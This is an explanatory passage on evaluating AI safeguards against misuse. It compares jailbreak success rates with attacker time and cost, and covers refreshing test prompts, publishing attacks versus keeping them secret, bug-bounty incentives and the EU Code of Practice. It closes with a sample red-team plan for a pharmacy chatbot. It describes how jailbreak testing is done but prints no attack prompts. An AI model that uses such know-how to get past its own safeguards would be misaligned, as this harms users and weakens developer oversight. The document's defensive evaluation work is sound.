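The steps don't include a minimum number of hours of red teaming or a maximum acceptable chance that an attack succeeds. That is probably unavoidable, because these limits should be different for a chatbot that can help with nerve agents and one that answers questions about opening hours. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* also gives developers an example of a safety case for safeguards against misuse. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough.

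### Success rate, time and cost

Attack success rates are easy to measure, and easy to compare when every system faces the same attacks. They are less useful for well-defended systems. If 2,000 static attempts all fail on both of two systems, the rates won't distinguish a system that an expert would break in an afternoon from one that would take months.

The time it takes to break a system is a better measure of how well the public is protected, because a longer search gives the developer more opportunity to notice the attacker. But that time is hard to interpret without knowing who the testers were. Hundreds of bounty hunters might spend a thousand hours on a system without success, and a specialist might then break it in ten hours. Testers can also get faster by learning from earlier systems, which would make a new system look weaker than it is.

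Measuring attacks by cost lets testers compare human attackers with automated ones and judge whether an attack is worth the attacker's money, but the cost depends on the method. If an expert's time is worth $200 an hour, the six hours spent on GPT-5.5 cost $1,200, less than a tenth of FAR.AI's lower bound for systems that its static search couldn't break. A test report should therefore give the method with the price. OpenAI reports spending more than 700,000 hours of processor time on automatic searches for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. Even at a dollar an hour, that would cost about 50 times the FAR.AI bound, but this is a measure of OpenAI's search effort rather than the cost of a successful attack.

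None of the three replaces the others. The most useful result would be a curve of $q(B)$, the share of attackers who succeed as their budget grows, from the start of this section. Plotting it requires many attackers per system, but tests that measure expert time usually have very few.

### Tests that renew their prompts

A published test becomes less useful as developers train on it, and a test that has become too easy no longer helps compare systems. OpenAI replaced its standard tests of disallowed content because they had become too easy. The newer set comes from real ChatGPT conversations, chosen because existing models handled them imperfectly.

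Renewing the test prompts makes progress harder to track. If a system scores 96% on last year's prompts and its successor scores 93% on this year's, the successor may be worse or the prompts may be harder. OpenAI deals with this by running older models on the current prompts, which works as long as those models are still available. It warns against comparing the results with scores from earlier reports.

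FAR.AI's method offers another solution, because it can draw another 1,000 combinations from the same stock of more than 100 million. Two such draws would share only about 0.01 combinations on average, so memorising one test would hardly help with the next. The results would still be comparable because the method of drawing stays the same. Developers can still train against the 67 components themselves, which FAR.AI would welcome because it wants companies to defend against known techniques. But a rising score would then be less and less informative about unknown techniques, so someone has to keep adding components.

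A test with fresh prompts is still static if the prompts weren't written in response to the system being tested. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took real conversations between users and GPT-5.5 and had the new model generate a new final reply. This is a good way to forecast average behaviour. For example, OpenAI used it to predict that about 8.6 in every 100,000 replies would break the harassment policy. But any adversarial users in those conversations were responding to GPT-5.5, so the forecast can't include what they would have tried next after seeing the new model's replies.

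### Secrecy and reproducibility

Testers have good reasons to keep successful attacks secret. Publishing them would help criminals and let developers block the exact prompts without fixing the weakness. But outsiders can't check a result they can't repeat, and a company with a bad score will want to know whether the testers made a mistake.

FAR.AI published its method and counts but not its full transcripts. It offers an unredacted report to governments, AI safety institutes and established researchers who ask. This seems a sensible compromise, although it lets FAR.AI decide which researchers qualify as established.

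Developers have a much weaker case for hiding a defence from the people testing it, because a test in which the attackers don't know how the defence works may only measure how long the secret lasts. Nasr and colleagues recommend that companies give red teamers the details of every defence in the system, and that academic researchers publish their code and make it easy for others to run attacks against their defences.

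### Bug bounties

Bounty programmes attract people who adapt and who might have ideas the company's own staff don't. The AI Security Institute mentions bounty platforms as one way to get third-party evidence.

An unclaimed reward can make a system look safer than it is, because people may not have tried to claim it. Suppose the reward for a universal jailbreak is $15,000, and an expert whose time is worth $100 an hour expects to need 200 hours for a 50% chance of finding one. The attempt would cost $20,000 in time and earn $7,500 on average, so the expert doesn't try. But a criminal who expects to make $100,000 from the jailbreak would still find the attempt worthwhile.

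A company that cites its bounty programme as evidence should report how many people took part, how long they spent and what they were allowed to do, as Anthropic did for its classifiers.

### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union has turned some of these ideas into commitments for the largest developers in its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Following the code is a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act, and developers can choose another, as Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The Commission's powers to enforce the underlying rules were due to begin on August 2, 2026.

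The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* applies only to models with "systemic risk", roughly the most advanced ones. The experts who led the drafting assumed it would cover 5 to 15 companies. Companies that sign it commit to a full risk assessment before they put a model on the market, lighter tests at chosen points, and continued monitoring afterwards. They also recognise the importance of continuously assessing whether their safeguards work and of considering the software around the model.

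Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) requires companies to use at least state-of-the-art methods to bring out a model's abilities, and to match those methods to the capabilities of likely misusers and the model's expected use. This amounts to asking for something close to a threat model, and it rules out trying a few low-effort prompts and reporting that the model can't do anything dangerous. However, measuring what an unguarded model can do, even with every tool a criminal might have, doesn't show whether a criminal could get past the classifiers meant to guard it.

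Another appendix requires independent outside evaluators. Kris Yotam's wiki article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes two exemptions, one for companies that can't find a qualified evaluator and one for models "similarly safe" to a model that already complies. Whether a model is similarly safe depends partly on whether it performs comparably on benchmarks. If those benchmarks include no adversarial users, a model could qualify for the exemption while being much easier to jailbreak than the compliant model.

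These commitments apply to developers, so the pharmacy chain has no testing duties under the Code. It can still ask its supplier for the results of the required tests. Those results will cover only the supplier's model, so the chain will have to test its own assistant.

### Testing the pharmacy assistant

The chain might start with a customer who has no special knowledge of AI, uses the public website and is willing to spend an evening trying to get either a dosing plan for their own illness or a way to alter a prescription. Testers could treat wedding speeches as a separate, minor problem so that they don't inflate the count of serious failures.

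It would then recruit 40 people of this kind and give each of them three hours with the assistant as customers see it, including the filter, the ordering tool and any message limit. The ordering tool should connect to dummy records. Testers would get a short description of the guards, and could hold long conversations and start again. They could share what they learned only with the organisers, so that their results stay independent.

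A tester succeeds if a pharmacist who reads the whole conversation decides that someone could act on the dosing plan or that the altered prescription might fool a colleague. The pharmacy chain should also give the assistant 1,000 questions from real customers and count how many it wrongly refuses, since an assistant that refused everything would pass the rest of the test.

Suppose none of the 40 succeeds. The rule of three gives a rough upper limit of 3/40, or 7.5%, and the exact calculation gives

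$$1 - 0.05^{1/40} \approx 7.2\%$$

The chain could then claim: "We are 95% confident that fewer than 8% of people like our testers could get a dosing plan or a usable altered prescription from this version of the assistant in three hours." This holds only if the testers resemble the customers who would try it and the pharmacists judge the results well. To lower the limit to 1%, the chain would need about 300 testers with no successes.

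The chain could not claim that adversarial users are unable to get medical advice from its assistant. If 1,000 people like the testers tried, the result would still be compatible with up to 72 of them succeeding. No tester spent a week on the problem, used software to send thousands of messages or copied a working prompt from a forum. If the developer replaced the underlying model the next month, the chain would need to run the test again before repeating even the narrower claim.
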